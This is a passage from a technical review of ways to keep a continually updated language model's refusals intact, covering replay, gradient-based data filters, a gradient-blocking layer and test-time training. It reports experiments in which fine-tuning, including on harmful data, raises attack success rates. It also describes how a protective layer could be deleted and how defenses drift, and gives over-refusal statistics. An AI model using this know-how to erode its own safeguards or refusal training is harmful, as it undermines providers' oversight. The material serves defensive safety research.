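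The model learned only one task in all of these experiments, so DER's half-percent penalty could occur just once or recur as the model learns more tasks.

### Supplied answers and matched outputs

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay over three tasks in a row, using the same sequences of code, German summaries and science questions on which undefended models became less safe. They also separated two things that a stored example can do. It can supply an answer for the model to imitate, or it can hold the model's outputs close to what they were. Their loss has a switch for each:

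L = CE(task) + β CE(stored answers) + α MSE(current logits, original logits)

MSE is the mean squared error. When β = 1 and α = 0, the model learns only from the supplied answers. When β = 0 and α = 1, it only matches the original model's outputs, as in DER, and when both are 1, it does both.

The store held 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful, paired with helpful answers. The researchers chose only requests that the original model handled correctly. They mixed all 500 examples into the 5,000 examples for each task.

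The table shows percentages averaged over three task orders. For each model, the first over-refusal column uses a hard set of harmless requests, and the second uses XSTest, an easier set.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal (hard) | Mistral over-refusal (XSTest) | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal (hard) | Llama over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tasks | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
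| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Supplied answers made Mistral far safer than it was at the start, but it then refused two thirds of the hard harmless requests. Output matching left both models roughly where they started. That's a good result for Llama, which rarely complied with harmful requests to begin with, but Mistral still complied with almost half of them.

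The two-word example suggests why. With logits of 5 and 1, the safe model already refuses 98% of the time, and output matching doesn't push it to refuse more. Training on a supplied refusal keeps widening the gap between the logits, because cross-entropy never reaches zero. This probably also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that share words with harmful ones.

Combining the two losses helped more on Llama than on Mistral. On Llama, it kept the attack success rate at 1.4% and cut over-refusal on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5%. On Mistral, it raised the attack success rate by 6 points and lowered over-refusal on the hard set by 6 points, a poor tradeoff with over-refusal at 60.5%.

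Replay also nearly eliminated the effect of task order on ASR. Across all six orders, the combined method's final ASR was 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. Without replay, Llama's ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%.

The models learned their tasks about equally well under every method. On Mistral, the average code score varied by less than a point. A provider that checked only ASR and task performance would therefore have chosen supplied answers and missed the fivefold rise in over-refusal.

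Changing the mix of examples reduces over-refusal somewhat. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the combined method with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in two task orders on Mistral. Over-refusal on the hard set fell by 11 and 15 points, to about 50%, while ASR rose by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other.

### Which examples to store

A public safety dataset is a risky substitute for a model's own safety training data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned four models on five separate tasks with 10% safety data. When they used BeaverTails, the public dataset that Guo and colleagues also used, three of the four models became much less safe, even though they had removed every answer labeled unsafe. Llama-3 gave harmful answers 31.6% of the time on average with BeaverTails and 6.3% with no safety data.

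Guo and colleagues got some benefit from replaying BeaverTails on Llama-2, so the dataset doesn't always do harm. But poor examples could be one reason their replay worked less well than Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's.

Fang and colleagues instead have the model write its own examples. They tell it that it once refused a request about a topic such as theft, ask it to repeat the request, and write the start of its reply. They do this for 38 topics, filter out duplicates and nonsense, and collect the model's answers to the remaining requests. They then use a second model to find the unsafe answers. For each of these, they tell the first model that the request is harmful and have it write a refusal. The process takes about 13 minutes on one GPU.

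On Llama-3, nearly all of the safety benefit came from correcting the model's answers before replaying them. Replaying the uncorrected answers left 5.9% of responses harmful, hardly better than no replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%, well below the 3.7% measured before fine-tuning. But Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and given Mistral's results with supplied refusals, it would be surprising if there were none.

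Replaying more safety examples doesn't always make a model safer. When researchers raised the share of safety examples from 10% to 30% while training Llama-3 on math, the rate of harmful answers on one test set rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suggest that the extra examples add noise, but they don't test that explanation.

### The refusal direction is a poor gauge

Output matching preserves a model's internals as well as its behavior, and one might hope to measure safety by checking those internals directly. Earlier research had found that refusals in many open models depend on a single direction in the activations. To find it, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the activations at one layer over 112 harmful requests and subtract the average over 112 harmless ones:

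r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They then compared each trained model's r with the original's. On Mistral, the cosine was 0.74 after training without replay and 0.72 after training on supplied answers. Although the direction had turned by about the same amount in both, the model trained without replay complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the one trained on supplied answers with 1.0%. Output matching kept the cosine at 0.98, but that model still complied with 46.7%.

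They also removed the direction from the activations to see how many refusals depended on it. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama but only 6% after training on supplied answers, so the trained model's refusals mostly depended on something else. That could be a different direction or just a different layer, since they tested only one layer, on 60 prompts.

A large turn in the refusal direction shows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become more or less safe. This is a drawback for defenses that hold the direction still. Asif and Amiri (2026, *RefusalGuard*) penalize any change to the activations within a small set of refusal directions taken from the original model. They report ASRs close to the original's after fine-tuning, which is useful if the original was safe. On a model like Mistral, the same penalty might preserve the model's faults and make them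 harder to correct.

### Frozen and rolling references

Output matching needs an earlier model as a reference, and Alssum et al. and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado both use the model as it was before any fine-tuning. Matching this fixed reference limits drift but preserves the original model's mistakes, which is why Mistral kept complying with 46.7% of harmful requests and Llama kept refusing three quarters of the hard harmless ones. A fixed reference also makes it harder for the provider to change what the model should refuse.

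A rolling reference avoids this by moving with the model, but small changes can then add up. A standard way to measure the change is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ₀ and μ₁,

KL = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2

Suppose the distribution represents some aspect of the model's behavior, and each update moves its mean by 0.1. Each update then produces a divergence of 0.1²/2 = 0.005 from the previous version, and these divergences add up to only 0.25 over 50 updates. But the mean has moved by 5 in total, so the divergence from the original is 5²/2 = 12.5. The original and final distributions share about 1% of their area.

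A penalty on the KL divergence doesn't prevent this if the reference is reset to the latest model before each update. Suppose the new training pushes the mean steadily in one direction with force c, and the penalty is λ times the KL divergence. The two balance when the mean is c/λ away from the reference. If c/λ is 0.1, a model with a frozen reference moves by 0.1 during the first update and then stays there. With a rolling reference, the model moves another 0.1 during every update.

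The example assumes that every update pushes the model in the same direction. If the direction were random each time, most of the movement would cancel, and the expected divergence after 50 updates would be only 0.25. Users who regularly object to refusals would push the model in a consistent direction, so a provider that learns from them should expect divergence closer to that in the example.

SafeAnchor's anchor loss uses a rolling reference, but its separate repair test compares the model's refusals with those of the original model. The anchor loss added only 1.3 points to the safety score after three subjects, so freezing its reference might make little difference over five updates, though it could matter a lot over fifty.

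The original version of DER lies in between. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* for image classifiers that learn from a continuous stream. It records each example's logits when the example arrives, so the stored logits come from many past versions of the model. Some of these logits may have been skewed by what the model had just been learning, so Buzzega and colleagues also offer a version that also trains on the correct labels, which became the combined method in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. If the logits for safety examples were recorded after the model had drifted, training on them would help to preserve the drift.

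A provider could train the updated model to match a frozen reference's outputs on requests that the original model handled well, and to give new answers where the original went wrong. Fang and colleagues' corrected examples come close to this, but they use supplied answers for everything. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's combined method applies both losses to every stored example. Splitting the examples between the two losses would be a simple experiment and might avoid some of the over-refusal.

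### Is it only forgetting?

Replay's success doesn't prove that the models had forgotten anything. Training on refusals makes a model refuse more, regardless of why it had been refusing less, and output matching keeps its answers stable regardless of what would otherwise change them. Mistral's drop from 52.1% to 1.0% can't have come from restoring forgotten behavior, because the original model had never been that safe.

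Better evidence comes from looking at which other abilities decline along with safety. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that excessively high learning rates lower scores on two safety tests, as well as on math, code and instruction following. With suitable settings, models learned new tasks almost as well and forgot little or nothing. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that training on legal or medical data harms default behaviors and robustness most. Refusing is a default behavior, so it could be fragile without being more fragile than other default behaviors.

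A lower learning rate doesn't fully prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety. Fang and colleagues used a learning rate one hundredth of Guo and colleagues', and Llama-3's rate of harmful answers on one safety test still rose from 10.5% to 22.9% while it learned math.

A model may also retain what it seems to forget. In one experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of learning a new one. Briefly retraining the model on half of the old data restored its answers to the other half, which it couldn't have given if it had lost the knowledge. If refusals survive in the same way, that would explain why 50 stored examples worked almost as well as 250.

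However, the methods designed to prevent forgetting have a mixed record. All of them reduced the attack success rate when Alssum and colleagues used them to preserve the safety training itself. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on a sequence of subjects, EWC and O-LoRA barely beat having no defense, probably because they were preserving what the model had learned about medicine and law instead of its safety training.

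EWC still did poorly when it was protecting the right thing, leaving ASR at 44.8% on math. But EWC isn't a great test of the theory. Buzzega and colleagues found that a version of it did far worse than replay on image tasks unrelated to safety, and they suggest that its estimates of which weights matter become unreliable as training goes on.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SEAM, argue that harmless data can teach a model to stop refusing. This is the best challenge to the forgetting account. To test it, they added alarming keywords to ordinary instructions that had harmless answers, so that Llama-3.1 refused most of the instructions at first. Then they trained the model on the original answers.

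The result depended on where the keywords were. With four keywords scattered through each instruction, the model initially refused 91% of the training requests, and after training it failed to refuse 69% of genuinely harmful ones. With the same four keywords in a block at the end, it initially refused 94%, but after training it failed to refuse 5% of the harmful ones. The model could learn to ignore a block at the end, but it had no such shortcut when the keywords were scattered, and it seems to have learned to refuse less in general.

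Forgetting alone doesn't explain this well, since the words, answers and amount of training were the same. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran each condition with only one random seed, but the difference between 69% and 5% is hard to attribute to chance.

Asif and Amiri also reject forgetting as a full explanation, because they found that the internal structure behind refusals shifts during fine-tuning. But their measurements come from training on ten harmful examples, which directly teaches the model to comply, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a model learns math.

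Both accounts are probably right, but for different data. Math problems don't contradict a model's refusals, so forgetting is the natural explanation when training on them weakens those refusals. But when a user objects to an unnecessary refusal and then gets an answer, the exchange is the kind of example that Wang, Hu and colleagues built deliberately. Replaying safety examples may not be enough for that data, because every update again trains the model to do the opposite of what those examples teach.

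### A stream with no end

Nobody in these experiments replayed examples over more than five updates, and a longer stream raises problems that five can't show.

The simplest problem is keeping the safety examples in the store. Buzzega and colleagues fill their store with a random sample of everything the model has seen, so each item is equally likely to remain. If a store with room for 500 examples started full of safety examples and the model then saw a million other examples, an average of 0.25 safety examples would remain. A provider would need to keep safety examples in a separate store, where ordinary data can't replace them.

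The model would also see the same examples very often. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, the model saw each one nine times. With the same three passes every five hours, it would see each one more than 5,000 times a year. It might then keep refusing those 500 requests while losing its caution about everything else. The provider would have to test on requests that are not in the store to notice this.

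Even good safety examples become outdated as the model learns. A model that learns laboratory techniques can give dangerous answers to questions it couldn't have answered before, and the examples stored earlier may include nothing similar. Fang and colleagues' method could generate new examples after each update. But the updated model would then be producing its own safety training data, so any drift in its behavior could be reinforced unless something else caught its mistakes. The model that checks the answers should therefore stay fixed, or at least not learn from the same users.

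Over-refusal may accumulate too. Supplied answers raised it on Mistral from 13.0% to 66.4% over three tasks, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured it only before the first task and after the last. It could have jumped during the first task and leveled off, or risen by about 18 points with each task. Testing the models saved after the first and second tasks would show how it rose and take little extra work.

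If over-refusal does keep rising, a provider could train the model to answer harmless requests it has wrongly refused, but this is risky because Wang, Hu and colleagues weakened refusals with that kind of data. Even Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's milder examples, harmless requests that the original model already answered, reduced safety somewhat when their share increased. The provider would do well to pair each wrongly refused request with a similar one that really is harmful, and to measure both wrongful refusals and harmful answers after every update.

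## Filtering which examples and gradients change the model

A filter tries to leave out damaging data instead of offsetting the damage with replay, so the provider doesn't have to store refusals or worry about teaching the model to refuse too often. When nearly all the data is harmless, reading the examples won't show which ones do damage, so these filters measure how each example affects the model. *DataShield* (2026) groups the filters by whether they use the loss, the gradient or the activations.

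### The pull towards pretraining

Bach and colleagues drop training examples with unusually large gradients. They base this on elasticity, a theory that Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. According to the theory, a safety-trained model tends to return to its pretrained behavior when trained further, because it learned from far more data in pretraining than in safety training.

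Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The model's capacity is limited, so fitting new data makes it fit the old data slightly worse, and the smallest datasets suffer most. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further:

N_pre · Δ_pre ≈ N_safe · Δ_safe

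Here N is the size of each dataset, and Δ is how far the model's outputs move away from that dataset, measured by KL divergence. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times the size of the safety data, a small disturbance would move the model's outputs 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data.

To test this, they trained base models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

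None of this shows that harmless data has the same effect, because the second round of training taught the opposite of the first. The theorem behind the spring analogy also assumes that the new dataset is much smaller than the safety dataset, which will eventually stop being true for a model that never stops learning.

Evidence from harmless data is less favorable to the theory. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained at length on ordinary tasks kept roughly the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training and did not return to pretrained levels. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models whose safety had worn away relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Safety training therefore leaves a trace, unlike stretching a simple spring that then returns to its resting length.

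Bach and colleagues extend elasticity to single examples. They suggest that an example produces a large gradient when the wanted answer conflicts with what safety training taught, so learning from it moves the model back towards its pretrained state. Their measurements support this only weakly, though the filter could work even if the theory is wrong. After training on large-gradient examples, Llama-3.1 was closer to its pretrained version and further from its safety-trained one than after training on medium-gradient examples, but any larger change to the model might have had the same effect. The gradients themselves pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights.

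### The selection rule

For each example, the size of the gradient is

G_i = ‖∇L(x_i, y_i; θ)‖

where x_i is the request, y_i the wanted answer and θ the model's current weights. For every batch of training data, the program does the following:

- It computes the loss on each example and discards those more than one standard deviation from the average, which removes about a third.
- It computes G_i for the rest and finds the median.
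- It trains on the examples closest to the median, up to a share ρ of the original batch. The default ρ is 0.2, so about six examples out of 32 remain.

The filter also removes examples with very small gradients, because the model learns little from them. Training on those examples instead made all three tested models safer but lowered their task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Bach and colleagues trained three models on Dolly, then on school math, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, using LoRA and one pass over each dataset. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench and the average score on the last three datasets, both averaged over the training stages.

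| Method | Qwen2.5-7B ASR (%) | Llama-3.1-8B ASR (%) | Qwen3-4B ASR (%) | Qwen2.5 task score | Llama-3.1 task score | Qwen3 task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 59.1 | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 | 58.9 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| Penalty for leaving the safe model's outputs | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 54.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 55.0 |
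| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 | 55.7 | 47.9 | 58.8 |
| Gradient filter | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 58.1 |

The filter had the lowest ASR on every model, and its task scores were close to or above those of undefended training. It used no safety examples. On Qwen3, though, its lead over O-LoRA is too small to mean much.

Averaging ASR over stages hides its trend, and the trend matters most for a model that keeps learning. With the filter, Llama-3.1's ASR had a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mostly to differences between stages. So at some stage the model's ASR was probably much higher than the 18.3% average.

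The order of the subjects also mattered more than the filter did. In two other orders, both starting with Dolly, the filtered Llama had ASRs of 1.0% and 0.8%. Random selection had an ASR of 7.8% in the first of these, well below the filter's 18.3% in the original order. The filter still beat the alternatives in every order tested.

### How strict to be

Bach and colleagues varied ρ on Qwen3 and ran the whole sequence each time:

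| Share of each batch kept (ρ) | ASR (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 59.3 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 58.1 |
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 57.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 57.2 |

They write that stricter filtering slightly reduces task performance, but in their figures the strictest setting has both the best task score and the lowest attack success rate.

Judging by the last row, most of the method's benefit may come from discarding examples with extreme losses. The loss check leaves about 68% of each batch, so at ρ = 0.6 the gradient rule keeps nearly nine tenths of what remains. ASR was still only 6.6%, compared with 16.6% for undefended training. If so, a provider could get most of the benefit while skipping the gradient computation, which makes training take about 50% longer. Computing the losses needs only a forward pass through the model. Bach and colleagues didn't test the loss check alone.

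### Losing the surprising examples

A large gradient often means that the model was wrong. Suppose the right answer is a single letter and the model gives it probability q. The gradient of the loss with respect to that letter's logit is q − 1. If the model gives the right letter a 95% chance, the size of this gradient is 0.05. If it gives only a 5% chance, the size is 0.95, 19 times as large. The loss also rises, from 0.05 to 3.0, so both parts of the filter tend to remove the example that would correct the mistake.

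The medical questions, which are multiple choice, show what this might cost. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, between the stage before medical training and the stage after it:

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Random selection | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Gradient filter | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

Qwen3 learned almost nothing from the medical data when the filter was on. Random selection also discards data but kept most of the gain, so which examples are kept seems to matter as well as how many. The Llama figure is within the variation between runs.

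The filtered model's good task scores come partly from forgetting less. Right after math training, Qwen3 solved 69.9% of the math problems when trained with the filter and 76.6% without it. By the end of the training sequence, it solved 61.8% with the filter and 40.4% without it. Qwen3 also gained more from the reading data with the filter than without it, so filtering didn't block all new learning.

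For a self-updating model, the tradeoff is that this filtering can also reject corrections the model needs. If a software library renames a function, a coding model will confidently use the old name, and the examples that correct it will have large gradients. A provider could set aside the rejected examples, check them more carefully and train on the useful ones alongside replayed refusals. That would cost more, and nobody has tested it.

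The filter's standard also changes as the model changes. G_i depends on the current weights, so if the model gradually comes to comply more often, it will assign higher probability to examples of compliance, and they will pass more easily. A rolling reference model has a similar problem. And because the rule keeps the middle of each batch, it would keep a fifth of the examples even if every one were harmful.

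### Size or direction

Gradient size is a rough measure of danger because it depends on answer length. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, Bach and colleagues found that answers averaged 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the large-gradient group, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the small-gradient group.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, avoid this by measuring direction. They train one copy of the model on harmful data and another on safety data, and record how the weights move in each case. For each table of weights, they then score an example by

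risk = û · d − û · s

where û is the update that the example would cause, scaled to length 1, and d and s are the harmful and safe directions, also of length 1. They add up the scores over all the tables.

They ranked 5,000 Dolly examples this way and trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of five groups of 1,000. From the riskiest group to the safest, ASR was 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. Without the scaling, the rates were 13%, 32%, 41%, 17% and 1%, so the ranking no longer identified the worst examples. This is evidence against filtering by raw gradient size, although Bach and colleagues' rule also removes small gradients and so doesn't depend on a perfect ranking.

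A directional filter may also discard less data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) filters Tulu 3, a large public training set, by removing only the 20% of examples whose gradients align most with unsafe responses. It computes gradients only through the model's last four blocks, which makes the method practical for about a million examples.

The drawback is that the provider needs harmful examples and up-to-date directions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the scores depend on which version of the model computes them. With a poorly chosen version, the group ranked riskiest produced an attack success rate of 38% instead of 71%.

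### A layer that blocks gradients

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds the filter into the model as a fixed layer after the last ordinary one. This layer is designed to let harmless examples train the layers below it and to stop harmful examples from doing so.

Let the row vector h be the activations that reach this layer. The provider runs about 100 harmful requests and answers through the model and looks for directions in which the resulting activations have almost no component. The columns of V are those directions, W = V Vᵀ, and hW is the part of h that lies along them. This part is close to zero for the harmful examples and usually larger for others.

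The new layer multiplies the activations by a number s that depends on W:

O(h) = s h, with s = h W hᵀ

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient passed down to h is

s g + 2 (g · h) hW

When hW = 0, s is zero as well, so both terms vanish and the example can't change anything below the layer.

The layer's output also vanishes, so Huang, Zeng and colleagues add an adapter that divides the activations by s, which restores them as long as s isn't exactly zero. But the adapter also cancels the layer's effect on the gradient during the backward pass. In a model with a single activation h = 1 and W = 0.001, the layer has a slope of 0.003 and the adapter a slope of about 333, so the gradient through both is multiplied by 1. By this algebra, the pair doesn't block any of the gradient by itself.

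What does the blocking in practice is an explicit gate, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues present as an approximation to the exact case. It computes

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero whenever r is at or below a threshold τ.

### Six settings

They tested the gate on two models with three sets of harmful data. They set τ at the highest r among the harmful reference examples, so that the gate blocked all of them, and then fine-tuned the last five ordinary layers on harmful data.

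| Model | Harmful data | ASR before (%) | ASR after, no defense (%) | ASR after, with gate (%) | Harmless examples let through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 4 | 100 |
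| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 3.5 | 69 |

The unchanged ASRs follow almost automatically from the setup, because the attacker trained on examples that the provider had already used to set the gate. If every gradient is zero, the weights don't change, so the ASR doesn't either.

The last column shows that, with BeaverTails, the gate also blocked 21% of harmless examples on Qwen and 31% on Llama, so the model couldn't learn from them. Covering more kinds of harm blocks more harmless examples. Directions that the harmful examples avoid completely exist only for small sets, between 13 and 91 examples in these tests, so larger sets need approximate ones. On Qwen, a gate that blocked 95% of the harmful examples let all harmless examples through when the provider built it from about 200 BeaverTails examples, but only a little over 60% when the provider used 500.

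### A threshold set once

The layers below the gate keep changing, so the same harmful request later produces different activations, but W stays the same. In a self-updating model, the gate must still separate harmful from harmless examples after months of ordinary training.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues continued training on Alpaca for four passes and checked all six settings every 20 steps. At each check, they chose a new threshold that blocked 95% of harmful examples. At least 95% of harmless examples passed at every check in five settings, and more than 75% passed in the sixth, so harmful and harmless examples stayed separable. The right threshold moved noticeably early on and then settled. Because they chose a new threshold each time, the results don't show that the original one would have worked.

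They froze the threshold in only one test, using Qwen3-14B and BeaverTails. The result depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate of further training | Harmful examples blocked (%) | Harmless examples let through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 100 | 79 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 78 |
| 0.00004 | 100 | 59 |
| 0.0003 | 0 | 100 |

At the middle rate, the model stayed safe, but the gate blocked two fifths of harmless examples. If that continued, the model would slowly lose its ability to learn. At the highest rate, the gate stopped working and more harmless data got through, which a provider tracking only that measure would have seen as an improvement.

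This test is the most relevant in the paper, but it covers only one model and one dataset. The paper also describes the further training inconsistently, as harmless in one place and as including some harmful examples that got past the gate in another. A provider would probably avoid the highest learning rate, but many updates at lower rates could eventually move the activations as far as one run at the highest rate. No experiment has tested this.

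The remedy is to recalibrate the gate after each update. The provider would run a few hundred stored examples through the current model, recompute W and choose a new τ. The repeated checks on Alpaca suggest that the new threshold, at least, would work.

### Keeping the gate in place

Huang, Zeng and colleagues designed the gate for models whose weights the public can download. They assume the attacker can't remove, bypass or replace the protected part. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker could delete the layer and its adapter without changing the model's answers. The researchers suggest merging the protected part with neighboring layers to make it harder to remove, but their work on this is preliminary.

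The assumption is much easier to meet when the provider runs the updates, as the paper notes, because users have no access to the training code.

In that setting, the extra layer is hardly necessary, because the provider can compute r for each example and leave out those below the threshold. This would also protect the output table, which the gate doesn't protect because it sits below that table, near the end of the model. The tests kept the table frozen, but an update to all the weights would change it. Neither the gate nor this filtering would stop updates made without gradients.

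### Harmless alone, harmful together

All these filters check examples one at a time, but the examples' effects on the model add up. Suppose a filter rejects any example that would move the weights by more than 0.01 in a harmful direction, and each accepted example moves them by 0.001 in that direction. After 10,000 examples, the weights have moved by 10, a thousand times the limit for a single example. SafeGrad's projection has a similar weakness because it removes conflicts one step at a time.

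Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked three models as they were fine-tuned on two harmless datasets. In all six cases, the weights moved steadily in the harmful directions, so these movements don't seem to cancel out as random ones mostly would.

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested how much choosing examples carefully can limit the damage fine-tuning does to safety. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data and fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1's weights on them for five passes, or 25 steps. They did this with three versions of the model that had received different amounts of safety training. ASR rose from 6% or less to between 53% and 55%, meaning the models complied with over half of the harmful requests. Random examples did more damage, raising ASR to between 63% and 83%. A second ranking method did worse than the first, and for one version its selection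 was more damaging than random examples.

This seems to conflict with the 3% that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured after training on their safest group. One likely reason is that they used LoRA, whose protection fades as the data grows. When Guo, Chen and colleagues used LoRA on one version of Llama-3.1, ASR was 24.5% after 100 unfiltered examples and 58.8% after 5,000. It is unknown whether 50,000 low-risk examples would remain low-risk together.

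The damage may also come late. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the weights made most of their movement in the harmful directions while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. A provider that sees little harm from the first thousand accepted examples therefore can't assume that the next thousand will do as little.

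## Test-time training, with and without a reset

The defenses described so far run inside training jobs that last minutes or hours. Test-time training can finish an update in a fraction of a second, because the model trains on the input in front of it and then continues with the new weights. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write this as an operation that turns weights and data into temporary weights:

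θ′ = T(θ, D)

D can be the user's prompt alone or a few related examples, and T is usually a handful of gradient steps. The safety problem a provider faces depends mostly on how long it keeps θ′.

### How long the new weights last

In the standard form, the provider discards θ′ after each answer and goes back to θ. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduces a method that trains a model on one hard problem at a time, such as making low-level code run faster. In each round, the model starts from an earlier attempt, produces a new one, receives a score and trains on the result. The method returns the best solution found, and the trained model has no further use.

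Other methods keep the updated weights throughout a long session. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses training as a kind of memory. Its model can look back directly at only about the last 8,000 tokens, and it stores older text by training on it. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes one gradient step to predict them better, so reading 128,000 tokens takes 128 updates. It also trains on its own output once it has written 1,000 tokens. The updates change only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, and a frozen layer beside each of these holds knowledge from pretraining.

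Tandon and colleagues prepared the starting weights for test-time training. During ordinary training, they ran the test-time updates, measured the prediction loss with the updated weights, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce it. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters and had learned only to predict text, so they had no refusal training for the updates to undo.

When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, their model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model that could look back at the whole text. This matters for safety because a developer's rules usually come at the start of a session, and a model like this might keep the gist of them but lose the exact wording.

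Some methods keep the updates for good. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known of these, SEAL, which is unrelated to SEAM, the self-destruction defense. Given a passage, the model writes a self-edit, a set of training examples for itself, sometimes with settings such as the learning rate. In an inner loop, the program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit with LoRA and tests it on questions about the passage. In an outer loop, it trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that raised the score. When the model answered questions without the passage in view, its accuracy was 32.7% before any update, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on the passage and a self-edit.

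Those figures come from one update at a time. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually fell. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, ran a version of SEAL on 100 passages in a row, and the final model answered only 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages correctly. An unmodified model that had never seen the passages got 28.2%, so the updates destroyed far more than they added. Their own method, SCoL, has the model choose which layers to update and scores each choice by

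reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average accuracy lost on earlier passages

SCoL kept 20.5%, much more than SEAL but less than the unmodified model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a similar decline with another method. After four updates of 500 facts each, the model retained 31% of its recall of the first set. At that rate, twelve updates would use up 90% of its capacity for such learning.

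Neither Zweiger and colleagues nor Wang, Gupta and colleagues measured refusals, but a model that has lost this much knowledge has probably lost some of its safety training too. SCoL also concentrated its updates in the network's last layer, which is worrying because Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the sensitivity of refusals rises sharply there, though they studied other models. An easy fix to try is to have SCoL's reward count lost refusals along with lost facts.

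### What a reset solves

A reset stops damage from accumulating, because any harm an update does to the model's refusals ends with that answer or session and the next one starts from θ. A reset also keeps old measurements useful. SafeAnchor has to find the safety-sensitive directions again after each subject because the model has changed, but if every short update starts from θ, directions measured on θ should stay reasonably accurate.

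The user gets an answer from θ′ before the reset, so a provider that has tested only θ has not tested the model that users talk to. Antonelli and colleagues updated ordinary chat models on unaltered harmful requests and measured the share of requests that produced a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries. The average share rose from 4% to 17%, although larger models changed little.

If the update depends only on the prompt, the provider can still test the system like any other model by running an update for each test request, because the update and the answer together form a fixed procedure. Sessions are harder to test because the response to a request also depends on everything the model has read before it. SafeAnchor's safety test runs 200 harmful requests in about 5 minutes, so repeating it after each of 100 sample sessions would take around 8 hours. A provider could do that before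 a release, but 100 sessions can't represent everything users might give the model.

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) carried updated weights through 12-turn conversations and found that updates on harmless text left harmful compliance close to a frozen model's. This is encouraging, but 12 turns is a short session.

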